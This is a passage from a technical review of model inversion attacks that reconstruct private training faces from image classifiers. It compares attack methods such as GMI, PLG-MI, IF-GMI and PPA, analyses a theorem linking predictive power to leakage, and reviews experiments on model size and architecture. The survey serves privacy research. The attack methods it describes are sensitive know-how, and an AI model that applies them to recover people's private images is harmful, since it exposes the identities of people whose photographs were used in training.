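In tests on one target model, GMI scored 21%. Training the discriminator on the target model's outputs raised this to 35%, and searching for a distribution raised it to 47%. Combining both changes with a term that favours images the target model classifies confidently raised the score to 72%. In the handwritten-digit experiment, KED-MI produced a recognisable 0 from a generator trained only on the digits 5 to 9.

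Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, object that KED-MI's objective doesn't really ask for a distribution. An average can never be lower than the lowest value being averaged, so the objective is smallest when the spread shrinks to zero around the single best latent vector. Their own attack, VMI, prevents this by minimising

average of −log p(y|G(z)) + γ KL(q‖p₀),

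where the average is over latent vectors drawn from the distribution q. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, the distribution from which the generator normally draws its latent vectors. It becomes infinite if q shrinks to a point. With γ = 0, the attack looks for one best image. With γ = 1, q approximates what Bayes' rule gives for the target model and the public prior. As γ grows without limit, the attack ignores the target model and produces ordinary public faces.

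This makes explicit a trade-off between accuracy and diversity that other attacks leave implicit. In one version of VMI, weighting the second term more heavily lowered attack accuracy from 57% to 23% but raised a measure of the images' diversity from 0.60 to 0.70. The objection to KED-MI is mathematically correct, but the collapse seems to have been incomplete in practice, since Chen and colleagues show reconstructions of a single person that vary in pose, expression and facial hair.

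Wang and colleagues also state an assumption behind all these attacks, that the private images are close to what the public generator can produce.

### Dividing up the generator, or reaching inside it

An ordinary generator mixes all kinds of faces in one latent space, so a search for one person can pick up other people's features. For each person in the private data, Yuan and colleagues' attack, PLG-MI, selects the public photographs that the target model scores highest for that person. If the person is a young man with blond hair, most of these photographs also show people with blond hair. The attacker then trains a generator that takes a class as well as a latent vector, and searches only the part of the latent space that belongs to the attacked class.

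Against one target model, PLG-MI reached 97%, compared with 63% for KED-MI and 21% for GMI. PLG-MI's relative lead was larger when the public photographs came from a collection unlike the private one. In that case, PLG-MI scored 55%, KED-MI 5% and GMI 2%.

A mismatch of this kind can leave the generator unable to produce the right face. In *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues address this by searching inside the generator. Their attack, IF-GMI, first optimises the latent vector as usual. It then goes through the generator's layers in order and adjusts the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, so it can produce images that no latent vector would. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the images from becoming unrealistic.

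The benefit depended on how closely the public images matched the private ones. With ordinary photographs as public data, PPA scored 96% against one face recogniser and IF-GMI 98%. With faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, PPA scored 63% and IF-GMI 95%. Searching deeper into the generator raised accuracy for the first few layers and then lowered it, because the later layers control fine detail and searching them starts to produce patterns that suit only the target model. Each additional layer gives the search more freedom and makes it more like the pixel-space attack that failed.

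### One target, many attackers

Each of these papers uses its own target models and copies of earlier attacks, so their numbers are hard to compare. For GMI against 152-layer networks trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs, Zhang and colleagues report 44% and Chen and colleagues 32%. Part of that gap may come from scoring, because Zhang and colleagues kept the best of several attempts while Chen and colleagues averaged over them. Wang and colleagues got only 7% from their own version of GMI on the same collection, and suggest that differences in the data split, the target model and the tuning could explain the lower figure.

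*MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks more fairly by running many of them under the same conditions. In each column of the table below, the target model, private photographs and public photographs are the same for every attack. The two columns use different target models, both with 152 layers.

| Attack | Main idea | Attack accuracy, small images | Attack accuracy, larger images |
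|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Search a generator's latent space | 15.3% | 7.3% |
| KED-MI | Search for a distribution, with a generator adapted to the target | 40.4% | 25.2% |
| GMI with LOMMA | Make the image convince several imitations of the target as well | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| IF-GMI | Search inside the generator | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| PPA | Use a steeper loss and select starts and results | 84.4% | 91.3% |
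| PLG-MI | Use a separate part of the latent space for each class | 99.8% | 92.6% |

On small images, GMI exposes about one face in seven from the target model, while PLG-MI exposes nearly all of them from the same weights. An attack's accuracy is therefore closer to a lower limit on what the model exposes than to a measurement of it, and a low score for one attack gives little assurance that another will also score low.

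The highest figures need some caution too. PLG-MI's images of small faces were much less realistic than PPA's by the benchmark's measure. Their distance from real photographs was 74, compared with 31 for PPA's. The accuracies also come from a standard evaluation classifier, the kind that Ho and colleagues found could greatly overstate accuracy. The real share of recognisable faces may well be below 99.8%, but inflated scores are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 15%.

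LOMMA is added to other attacks to avoid patterns that only one network would assign to the attacked person. The attacker trains other models to imitate the target, then looks for an image that they all assign to that person. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network is less likely to work on the others. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with three different models trained on the same private photographs. GMI scored at most 32% against any one of them, but 67% against all three together. Some of that gain may come from additional information in the extra models, whereas LOMMA's imitations learn only from the target.

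Access to the weights also mattered less than the quality of the attack. A method called LOKT uses only the name that the target model predicts to train substitute models, then attacks those. It reached 83.4% on the small images, while GMI, which had the target's full weights and gradients, reached 15.3%. On the larger images, LOKT reached only 32.8%.

### What the generator filters out

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradients driving these attacks, taken with respect to the pixels, look like noise even when the attack ends in a recognisable face.

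Their explanation is geometric. The images a generator can produce form a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of all possible images. At any point on it, some directions run along the surface and lead to other realistic images, while the rest lead off it. When the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the latent vector, only the part of the pixel gradient that runs along the surface has any effect. If J is the table of slopes of every pixel with respect to every latent number, and g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, a small step of size η in the latent space changes the image by approximately −ηJJᵀg, which always lies along the surface. The generator therefore filters the gradient at every step, as well as ensuring that the final image is realistic.

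Peng and colleagues defined an alignment score to measure how much of the gradient lies along the surface. It is the length of that part divided by the gradient's full length, so a score of 1 means the whole gradient lies along the surface. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for a surface of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions, or about 0.14 for 256 dimensions out of 12,288.

For ordinary face recognisers, the scores during an attack stayed only slightly above those for random directions, even as the target model's confidence rose steadily. In a related measurement on training images, two ordinary models scored about 0.15 and 0.18. A score of 0.18 means that only about 3% of the gradient's squared length lies along the surface (0.18² ≈ 0.032). Gradient descent on the pixels also follows the other 97%, which fits the results Zhang and colleagues obtained without a generator.

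That 97% is probably not all noise. The public generator defines the surface, and a private face may lie somewhat off it. IF-GMI gains accuracy by going outside the set of images that latent vectors can reach, so some directions off the surface must be useful to an attacker.

Peng and colleagues then proposed that a model is more vulnerable when its gradients align better with the surface of natural images. To test this, they gave a trained face recogniser further training that rewarded alignment. They estimated the surface with part of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They attacked the original and three of the altered models in the same way.

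| Target model | Alignment score in training | Accuracy on unseen photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Models A and B recognised people slightly less well than the ordinary model but were slightly easier to invert. This suggests that the form of the gradients affects leakage separately from accuracy. But the effect is small (under 3 points for nearly double the alignment) and reverses for model C. Peng and colleagues attribute the reversal to accuracy lost through too much alignment. That may be right, but alignment alone still doesn't predict which of the four models leaks most.

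A second experiment more strongly supports the idea that gradient noise hinders attacks. Peng and colleagues changed only the attack, replacing each gradient with an average over slightly altered copies of the image. Averaging tends to cancel noise that differs between the copies and keep the directions they share. The researchers tested this with PPA on three kinds of network and two face datasets. Attack accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points in all six cases when the alterations were crops, flips and small rotations, and by 2 to 5 points when they were random noise.

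### Guarantees for generators, and why they stop there

None of these attacks has been proven to succeed, but there are such proofs for recovering the latent vector from a generated image. Lei and colleagues' layer-by-layer method provably recovers the vector exactly, with high probability, if the generator's weights are random and its layers widen enough.

Random weights help because, for a given input, about half the ReLU units in a random layer are on, and each of these gives one linear equation for the layer's input. If the layer has comfortably more than twice as many units as inputs, there are more equations than unknowns, and they have only one solution. The same step can then be repeated on each earlier layer, back to the latent vector.

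Ma and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent also succeeds for a two-layer convolutional generator with random weights, even when part of the image is missing. In their experiments, descent also worked for deeper generators and for trained weights. But it isn't reliable for every trained generator. In Lei and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, descent nearly always missed the best solution.

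These guarantees don't carry over to a trained classifier. A generator widens from a short latent vector to a large image, so each layer supplies plenty of equations for recovering its input. A classifier reduces 12,288 input numbers to 1,000 logits, which leaves too few equations to determine the input. The proofs also require random, independent weights, but training makes a classifier's weights depend on the data and on each other.

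The attacker also has only a class name, with no image to work back from. Even a method that always found the latent vector with the lowest identity loss could return a 6 instead of a 0.

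## What does the theorem linking predictive power to inversion prove?

The attacks show that deep classifiers can expose a great deal about their classes, but not why some expose more than others. Zhang and colleagues addressed that question with the theorem behind their "two sides of the same coin" claim that highly predictive models are unavoidably vulnerable to inversion. The theorem is correct if one of its terms has the right definition, but it supports a much narrower conclusion.

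### The theorem and its proof

Each input has a sensitive part x_s and a non-sensitive part x_ns. The attacker knows x_ns and the label y, and wants to infer x_s. Several values of x_s are usually possible, so the complete answer is the distribution p(X_s|y, x_ns), which gives the probability of each value among cases with that label and x_ns.

The attacker approximates this distribution with the target model f, using Bayes' rule:

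p_f(x_s|y, x_ns) = p_f(y|x_s, x_ns) p(x_s|x_ns) / p_f(y|x_ns).

The first factor is the model's output and the second is the attacker's prior. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1, so it has to be the model's output averaged over the prior.

The theorem applies the earlier definition of predictive power to one label and one non-sensitive part at a time. U_f(x_ns, y) is the average of

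g(x_s) = log [p_f(y|x_s, x_ns) / p_f(y|x_ns)]

over the true distribution p(X_s|y, x_ns). Theorem 1 compares two models. If U is at least as large for the first model as for the second at every label, the distribution recovered from the first is at least as close to the true one. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), the average under p of log p − log q, which is 0 when p and q are identical.

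The proof takes the logarithm of Bayes' rule:

log p_f(x_s|y, x_ns) = log p(x_s|x_ns) + g(x_s).

Averaging over the true distribution turns g(x_s) into U_f. Subtracting both sides from the average of log p(X_s|y, x_ns) then gives

D(true‖recovered) = D(true‖prior) − U_f.

The first term on the right doesn't involve the model, so a model with a larger U_f always leaves the attacker a smaller distance from the truth. Zhang and colleagues subtract one model's distance from the other's, which cancels this term before it appears. Writing the term out shows that the theorem is an identity. Predictive power is the amount by which the model reduces the attacker's distance, so predictive power and vulnerability to inversion are the same quantity by definition.

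A distance can't be negative, so U_f can't exceed D(true‖prior). This limit depends on the data, not the model, and a model that outputs the true probabilities reaches it. If a model's probabilities are exactly right, an attacker with the right prior and unlimited computing power can recover the exact distribution of the sensitive part. The choice of architecture or training method can't prevent this, because the attacker's calculation uses only the model's outputs.

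### Three models that classify alike

Suppose the sensitive part is a single gene variant that half the population carries, and there is no non-sensitive part. Two labels, y and "other", are equally common. The variant is carried by 90% of people with label y and 10% of the rest. The distance from the true distribution for label y to the prior is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

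| Model | Probability of y for a carrier | Probability of y for a non-carrier | Recovered probability of the variant, given y | U_f (nats) | Remaining distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Hesitant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.142 | 0.226 |
| Overconfident | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0015 | 0.367 |

All three models predict y for carriers and "other" for non-carriers, and all three lead the attacker to guess that a person with label y carries the variant. Both the predictions and the guesses are right 90% of the time. Yet by the theorem's measure, the overconfident model is hardly more revealing than no model. This is because one in ten people with label y lacks the variant. For that person the gain is log(0.001/0.5), or −6.2, which almost cancels the total gain from the other nine.

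By the theorem's measure, a less accurate model can even be more vulnerable. Halving the calibrated model's probabilities for y, to 0.45 and 0.05, produces a model that never predicts y and is right only half the time. But the denominator in Bayes' rule halves too, so U_f for label y is still 0.368 and the attacker still recovers 0.9. For the label "other", U_f is 0.182. Both values are far above the 0.0015 of the overconfident model, which is right 90% of the time.

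The overconfident model's low score doesn't make it private either. An attacker who reads in the documentation that the model is 90% accurate can replace 0.999 with 0.9 and recover the true distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat p_f as the best result an attacker can achieve, but that holds only for an attacker who uses the model's probabilities uncorrected. An attacker who corrects them does equally well against all three models.

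### What the attacker must know and compute

The identity assumes that the attacker knows the prior. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning it from public data, as their attack does with a generator, but an error in the prior can reverse the ranking. Suppose the attacker believes that only 10% of people carry the variant. The attacker then recovers a probability of 0.5 from the calibrated model, at a distance of 0.368 from the truth. The attacker recovers 0.991 from the overconfident model, at a distance of only 0.155, because the model's error offsets the error in the prior.

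The difficulty is worse with images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the recovered distribution gives no probability to something that actually occurs. Private photographs generally differ at least slightly from every image that a generator can produce. Strictly speaking, the divergence is then infinite for every target model, so the theorem can't be used to rank them.

The proof also requires the denominator p_f(y|x_ns) to be the model's output averaged over the prior, though it's natural to read it as the output when the sensitive part is masked. Suppose the calibrated model outputs 0.3 when the variant is masked, while the average over the prior is 0.5. Using 0.3 would give a predictive power of 0.879, above the ceiling of 0.368, and a negative distance, which is impossible. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured predictive power as the drop in test accuracy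 without the sensitive features, so those experiments don't test the theorem directly.

Even an attacker with the right prior has to run the model on every possible sensitive part to calculate p_f exactly. That takes two runs for one gene variant, but 256^12,288 runs for a 64 by 64 pixel photograph with 256 levels in each of three colour channels. The theorem therefore compares the results of attackers with unlimited computing power. Real attackers have to search, and the theorem does not distinguish a model whose identity loss is convex from one whose loss has many poor local minima.

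It can be computationally hard to determine what an output reveals about its input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether all permitted inputs that lead to a given range of outputs lie within a given distance of each other. Two permitted inputs that lead to that range but lie farther apart are enough to prove that the answer is no, but a polynomial-time method that always gave the right answer would imply that P = NP. The paper defines a network as resistant to inversion if many unlike inputs share an output. This definition ignores the prior, which may make one of those inputs far more likely than the rest.

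### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not involve parameter count. A table with two entries and a network with a billion parameters have the same U_f if they give the same outputs. A larger network is more vulnerable by this measure only if the extra size improves the probabilities it outputs. A network that becomes overconfident as it grows would count as less vulnerable.

The theorem doesn't cover individual people either, because U_f is an average. In the gene example, for people with label y who lack the variant, the calibrated model gives the truth a probability of only 0.1, while the hesitant model gives it 0.4. For those people, the model that ranks as safer under the theorem brings the attacker closer to the truth.

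The average also covers the whole population, not the training set, so memorised details that don't hold for other people lower a model's score. If a model has ten training records, five for each label, there is about a 35% chance that the variant matches the label in all ten. A model that fitted such a set very closely would resemble the overconfident model. Its probability of 0.999 would be nearly perfect for the people in its training set, but its score under the theorem would still be close to zero. The face recogniser that Torp and colleagues trained on shuffled names is an extreme case, because it could only memorise.

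### A rival account based on overfitting

A theory published two years earlier suggests the opposite. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, link privacy risk to overfitting. They define generalisation error as a model's average loss on new records minus its average loss on training records, averaged over possible training sets. A model overfits if this gap is large.

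The simplest result concerns membership inference. The attacker runs the model on a record and declares it a member of the training set if the model classifies it correctly. If the model is 100% accurate on training records and 80% accurate on new ones, the attacker declares every member a member, but also 80% of non-members. The difference between these two rates, here 20 percentage points, is the membership advantage. For this attack, the advantage always equals the generalisation error, so every classifier that overfits leaks some information about membership.

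For model inversion, Yeom and colleagues consider attacks that infer one missing attribute of a record. They define the attribute advantage as

Pr(correct guess for a training record) − Pr(correct guess for a record from the population).

They then analyse the warfarin attack in a simplified form. The attribute has two equally likely values, and changing it moves the model's prediction by an amount τ, called its influence. The model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_S on training records and σ_D on new ones. The attacker tries both values and keeps the one whose prediction is closer to the real outcome, so they go wrong only if the error exceeds τ/2 in the wrong direction. Their advantage is

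½[erf(τ/(2√2 σ_S)) − erf(τ/(2√2 σ_D))],

where erf(z/√2) is the probability that a bell-curve error lies within z standard deviations of its mean.

The table shows the result when errors are twice as large on new records (σ_S = 1 and σ_D = 2).

| Influence τ | Correct guesses, training records | Correct guesses, new records | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
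| 8 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.3 points |

If the attribute has no influence, the attacker learns nothing about it from the model. If its influence is very large, the attacker is right about almost everyone, and the advantage nearly vanishes again. Overfitting therefore matters most when the influence is moderate. If the model doesn't overfit, σ_S equals σ_D and the advantage is exactly 0, even if the attacker guesses every person's attribute correctly.

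The two theories appear to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for a given performance on the training data, a model that overfits more has less predictive power, so one theory predicts higher risk where the other predicts lower. They attribute the difference to Yeom and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows the full joint distribution of features and labels. Such an attacker already knows p(X_s|y, x_ns) and can learn nothing more about it from the model.

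That difference matters, but the subtraction in the definition matters more. The attack in the table uses only the model, its typical error and how common each value is, and the definition still excludes whatever the attack reveals equally about everyone. Yeom and colleagues chose this deliberately. They considered comparing the attacker with someone who has no access to the model, but objected that a more accurate model would then score as riskier even if it had learned only a general trend. In their view, the model isn't responsible for such trends because they already exist in the world, whereas Zhang and colleagues count them as the leak.

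The choice of definition also determines whether inversion is a separate danger from membership inference. An attacker who guesses attributes more accurately for training records than for other records can test for membership by guessing a person's attribute and declaring them a member if the guess is right. Yeom and colleagues prove that this test's membership advantage equals the attacker's attribute advantage, so under their definition a model that completely resists membership inference can't be open to inversion. Such a model can still be open to inversion under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because a general relation between faces and names doesn't reveal which photographs were in the training set.

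Yeom and colleagues also show that a model can leak without overfitting. They describe a dishonest training algorithm that uses secret keys to turn each training record into extra, random-looking records and adds them to the training data. Someone who has the keys can compute the extra inputs for any person and check whether the model returns the planted labels. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so its generalisation error hardly changes, but the planted labels expose membership almost completely. The researchers got this to work on deep image classifiers. The example shows that a small gap between training and test performance doesn't guarantee that a model is private. It requires a malicious trainer, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks leak in this way.

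### Influence without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues took the idea of influence from a 2016 paper by Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*. That paper compares an attacker who can query the model with one who can't, which is close to the definition Yeom and colleagues later set aside. Both attackers have unlimited computing power.

The exact results are for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, when every combination of inputs is equally likely. The influence of an input is the share of combinations in which flipping it changes the output. The attacker knows the output and every input except the sensitive one, and runs the model with both possible values of that input. If the two results differ, only one matches the known output, so the attacker learns the sensitive value. Otherwise they have to guess. They are right with probability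 ½ + influence/2, compared with ½ without the model, and no attack can do better.

Neither the training method nor the training data affects this result. Accuracy can't explain the differences between models either, because every model is perfectly accurate in this game, where the label is the model's own output. For a parity function, which depends on whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd or even, every input has an influence of 1 and the attacker is always right. For a function that gives one output when all ten inputs are "yes" and the other output otherwise, each input has an influence of 1/512, and the attacker's advantage is about a tenth of a percentage point.

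This agrees exactly with Zhang and colleagues' identity. When flipping the sensitive input would change the output, knowing that input raises the probability of the correct label from ½ to 1, a gain of log 2. Otherwise the gain is 0. Average predictive power is therefore the influence multiplied by log 2, which is 0.693 nats for parity and 0.0014 for the ten-input function. Both models reach the maximum their task allows, but the maximum for parity is about 500 times higher. Differences in predictive power between models for different tasks therefore reflect the tasks more than how well the models were trained.

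Theorem 1 assumes that the attacker knows the other inputs, x_ns, exactly. If that information is slightly wrong, high predictive power can be useless to the attacker. Suppose the model is a 50-input parity function and the attacker has a 95% chance of being right about each of the other 49 inputs. The same attack's success rate falls from 100% to 50.3%, because each error reverses the attacker's conclusion. Wu and colleagues call this invertibility interference. Parity is an extreme case, since most useful models don't reverse their output whenever any input changes.

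### Counting people outside the training set

Two of the people who worked on Theorem 1 later helped develop a definition that explicitly covers the whole population. In *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) argue that a recognisable face harms the person it shows even if it matches no photograph in the training set. In their definition, the attacker receives the model, a random person's label and the non-sensitive part of that person's record, then makes one guess at the sensitive part. The attacker's advantage is their success rate minus the rate they would achieve if the sensitive part were unrelated to the rest of the record.

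In the gene example, the advantage is 90% minus 50%, or 40 points, for all three models. This definition captures the harm from the overconfident model, whose score under Theorem 1 is near zero. But an attacker who already knew that 90% of people with label y carry the variant would have the same advantage without looking at the model, so the definition measures how strongly the data link the label to the secret, and only partly what the model adds. An appendix to the paper discusses alternatives that compare attackers with and without the model.

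*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2022) describes a similar difficulty with attacks that infer statistical properties of a training set. Such attacks are hard to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, which is to model the statistical properties of a distribution. No definition can settle whether a true generalisation about a group breaches its members' privacy. For a face recogniser, the case for calling it a breach is strong, since each "group" is one person.

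The definitions also lead to different conclusions about differential privacy. Yeom and colleagues prove that it limits the membership advantage to e^ε − 1, or about 10.5 points at ε = 0.1. Since every attribute attack yields an equally successful membership test, the same limit applies to their attribute advantage. For population-wide inversion, the corresponding limit in Wang, Zhang and Jia's analysis, in its simplest form, is

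(e^(nε) − 1)/(e^(nε) + 1),

where n is the number of training records. With 30,000 records and ε = 0.1, this is indistinguishable from 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Bringing the limit down to 10 points would require an ε of about 0.000007, which is too strict for the model to learn anything useful. They conclude that differential privacy can't prevent inversion at a reasonable cost in performance. Strictly, their theorem shows only that the guarantee is too weak to exclude inversion, and a particular private model might still resist it.

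In their experiments, most attacks were about as successful on people outside the training data as on people in it, which fits the population view better than the overfitting view. The exception was GMI, Zhang and colleagues' generator-based attack, which exposed training data more than test data. The researchers suggest that its target network overfitted more, or that access to the weights made the attack sensitive to small differences, but they tested neither explanation.

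### What later experiments can contradict

The theorem is an identity, so experiments can't refute it, but later work bears on the broader claim that better models are unavoidably easier to invert. Qiu and colleagues report that most newer attacks work better against models with more predictive power. Peng and colleagues object that predictive power alone doesn't explain vulnerability, since two of their altered face recognisers were less accurate than the original but easier to invert. They also found that the alignment between a model's gradients and the surface of realistic images stays roughly constant as accuracy changes, so alignment seems to be a separate factor.

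Peng and colleagues use "predictive power" to mean test accuracy, so their two models are counterexamples to the idea that lower accuracy always means less leakage. They don't conflict with Theorem 1, which allows a less accurate classifier to have a higher U_f.

Smith and colleagues report that leakage closely tracks a model's robustness to adversarial changes, across many defences and training methods. This is also compatible with the theorem, because U_f doesn't depend on whether people can see a feature. If a faint pixel pattern and the shape of a nose predict a name equally well, they contribute equally to U_f, but only the nose would help someone recognise the person in a reconstruction.

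## Do stronger classifiers leak more in experiments?

The paper that contains the theorem also gave the first experimental support for the link. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack, GMI, on three recognisers of the same 1,000 faces. Attack accuracy was 28% on VGG16, a plain 16-layer network; 44% on the 152-layer ResNet-152; and 46% on face.evoLVe, then a state-of-the-art face recogniser. They concluded that more sophisticated models with more predictive power are more susceptible to attack.

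The comparison can't separate the two claims in that conclusion, because the three networks differ in depth, layout and probably accuracy. The paper doesn't give the test accuracy or parameter count of any of them, and depth is a poor guide to parameter count here. The standard VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet-152, though most of them are in its final layers, which shrink when the input images are small.

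The gap between the networks also depends on what the attacker starts with:

| What the attacker has | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture of the person | 28% | 44% | 46% |
| A blurred photograph | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| A photograph with all identifying features covered | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| A photograph with only the centre of the face covered | 78% | 80% | 82% |

The order of the networks never changes, but the difference between the first and last falls from 18 points to 4. The two rows with covered photographs come closest to the setting of Theorem 1, where the attacker knows the non-sensitive part of the input. In those rows, the networks differ by only 4 to 6 points.

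A separate experiment in the same paper tested how much public data the attacker needs. It included LeNet, a far smaller network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. With the most public data, GMI scored 81% on LeNet, 78% on the VGG network and 77% on face.evoLVe. With a tenth as much, it scored 75%, 72% and 70%. The order changed at intermediate amounts, but the three networks were never more than 5 points apart. LeNet therefore leaked about as much as a state-of-the-art network.

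### Changing how well a network learns

Zhang and colleagues also ran more controlled tests, in which they raised a network's predictive power in three ways. They trained it on more photographs of each person. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. They also used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Across several architectures, the attack generally worked better on networks with higher predictive power, which they measured by how much test accuracy fell without the sensitive features.

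None of these changes makes a network noticeably larger. Extra photographs and dropout add no parameters, and batch normalisation adds only two for each channel of a layer. The changes mainly affect how well the network generalises to new photographs. All three usually reduce overfitting, so the trend is hard to reconcile with the theory that inversion succeeds because of overfitting. The evidence from batch normalisation is the least clear, because it also changes the gradients that the attacker follows.

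Qiu and colleagues repeated the test in their benchmark, using newer attacks on versions of ResNet-152 with different predictive power. Most attacks scored higher as predictive power rose. The trend was steadier for more recent attacks, such as PPA and PLG-MI, than for GMI and KED-MI. Model size can't explain this result, because every version had the same architecture. But the researchers don't explain how they varied predictive power, so some other property of the networks may also have changed.

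Torp and colleagues trained two networks of the same general design, ResNet-152 and the 18-layer ResNet-18, on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people. They trained each network once in full and once with an early stop, then attacked all four models with PPA.

| Target model | Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Full | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-152 | Stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% |
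| ResNet-18 | Full | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Stopped early | 89.0% | 62.0% |

Stopping training early lowered test accuracy by about 4 points and attack accuracy by 25 points for ResNet-152, and by 6 and 28 points for ResNet-18. Using ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-18 changed attack accuracy by only about 2 points, lowering it with full training and raising it with early stopping.

This is the clearest evidence that leakage rises with accuracy when the architecture is fixed, but it doesn't prove that accuracy is the cause. For example, a network trained for less time also tends to be less confident, and the attack works by following the network's confidence. Even with early stopping, the evaluation classifier recognised more than 60% of reconstructions, so the less accurate models were far from private.

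### Larger networks are not consistently easier to invert

Among Torp and colleagues' undefended models, the smaller ResNet-18 leaked more than ResNet-152 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The PPA attack scored 63% against ResNet-18 and 50% against ResNet-152, and a second attack, IF-GMI, scored 91% and 79%. ResNet-18 was also more accurate, at 85.9% compared with 83.8%, so the result contradicts the idea that size drives leakage but fits the idea that accuracy does. On FaceScrub, the smaller network leaked slightly more despite being slightly less accurate, but a difference of 2 points between single training runs means little.

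Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024) tested a larger set of models in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*. They trained 15 undefended networks on FaceScrub, attacked each with PPA, and reported test accuracy and attack accuracy for all of them. Seven of the networks belong to the RepVGG family, whose standard versions range from about 8 million to more than 100 million parameters.

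| RepVGG version, smallest first | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | 94.90% | 85.2% |
| A1 | 95.34% | 87.9% |
| B0 | 95.50% | 90.2% |
| A2 | 95.25% | 87.5% |
| B1 | 95.65% | 84.3% |
| B3 | 94.55% | 80.7% |
| D2 | 92.05% | 67.1% |

Leakage rises with size at first and then falls, and the two largest networks are the least exposed. They are also the two least accurate. Across all 15 networks, the correlation between test accuracy and attack accuracy is 0.87, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. It is still 0.77 without D2, which is unusually low on both measures. (The paper gives two attack accuracies for one network, DenseNet-121, 78% and 88%, but the overall correlation is nearly the same with either.)

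Differences in test accuracy leave much of the variation in leakage unexplained. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have almost the same test accuracy (94.7% and 94.6%), but attack accuracy is 91% for ResNet-34 and 83% for ResNet-50. ResNet-34 is the most vulnerable of the 15 networks but only the eighth most accurate.

An experimenter can also change the number of parameters in a RepVGG network while keeping everything else the same. During training, a typical block has three parallel branches: a filter covering 3 by 3 pixels, a filter covering a single pixel, and a connection that carries the block's input to its output. After training, the owner can merge the three branches into one 3-by-3 filter that gives exactly the same output. This removes about a tenth of the filter weights, since each pair of channels now needs nine weights instead of ten.

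Koh and colleagues point out that the merged network also has the same gradients, so merging doesn't change the attacker's search. In their tests, attack accuracy went from 85.2% to 86.1% after merging for the A0 version, and from 80.7% to 80.6% for B3. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also gives reason to expect no change, because it involves only a model's outputs. Removing parameters gives no protection unless it changes the function the network computes.

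*GAMIN*, by Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), and a later paper by Zhou and colleagues (2023) both report that more complex networks were harder to invert when the attacker had weaker access. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with full access to the weights. One plausible reason is that an attacker without gradients has to learn how the target behaves by querying it, which takes more queries when the behaviour is more complex. If so, the complex networks may contain just as much information about their training data as simpler ones, but in a form these attacks couldn't extract.

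### The layout of a network has its own effect

Koh and colleagues' main experiment concerns skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. If the block computes g(z), its output with a skip connection is z + g(z), which has a slope of 1 plus the slope of g. A gradient can therefore pass back through the block even where g is almost flat. This makes very deep networks trainable, and Koh and colleagues suspected that it also helps attackers.

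They removed the skip connections from one stage of a network at a time, retrained it, and attacked it again. Removing connections usually lowers test accuracy, which could reduce leakage by itself, so they saved each network at several points during training and compared versions with similar test accuracy. Removing the connections in the last stage lowered attack accuracy by about 10 to 15 points for ResNets and 30 to 35 points for DenseNets, which join a block's input to its output instead of adding the two.

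This experiment changed the network's layout without changing its accuracy. The network's size also stayed nearly the same, because most skip connections in a ResNet contain no parameters. This is strong evidence that a network's accuracy and size don't by themselves determine how accurate an attack on it will be. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) compared VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 and also found that architecture affected leakage. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 did not increase the measured risk.

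It is less clear that removing skip connections leaves less private information in the network. Koh and colleagues found that ResNet-101 gave most of the final reconstructions a probability close to 1 with or without the last stage's skip connections, yet attack accuracy was 24 points lower without them. The search still found images that scored highly on the target model, but more of them scored highly only on that model. An attack adapted to the altered network might do better, and Smith and colleagues study such attacks.

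### The evaluation classifier can affect the ranking

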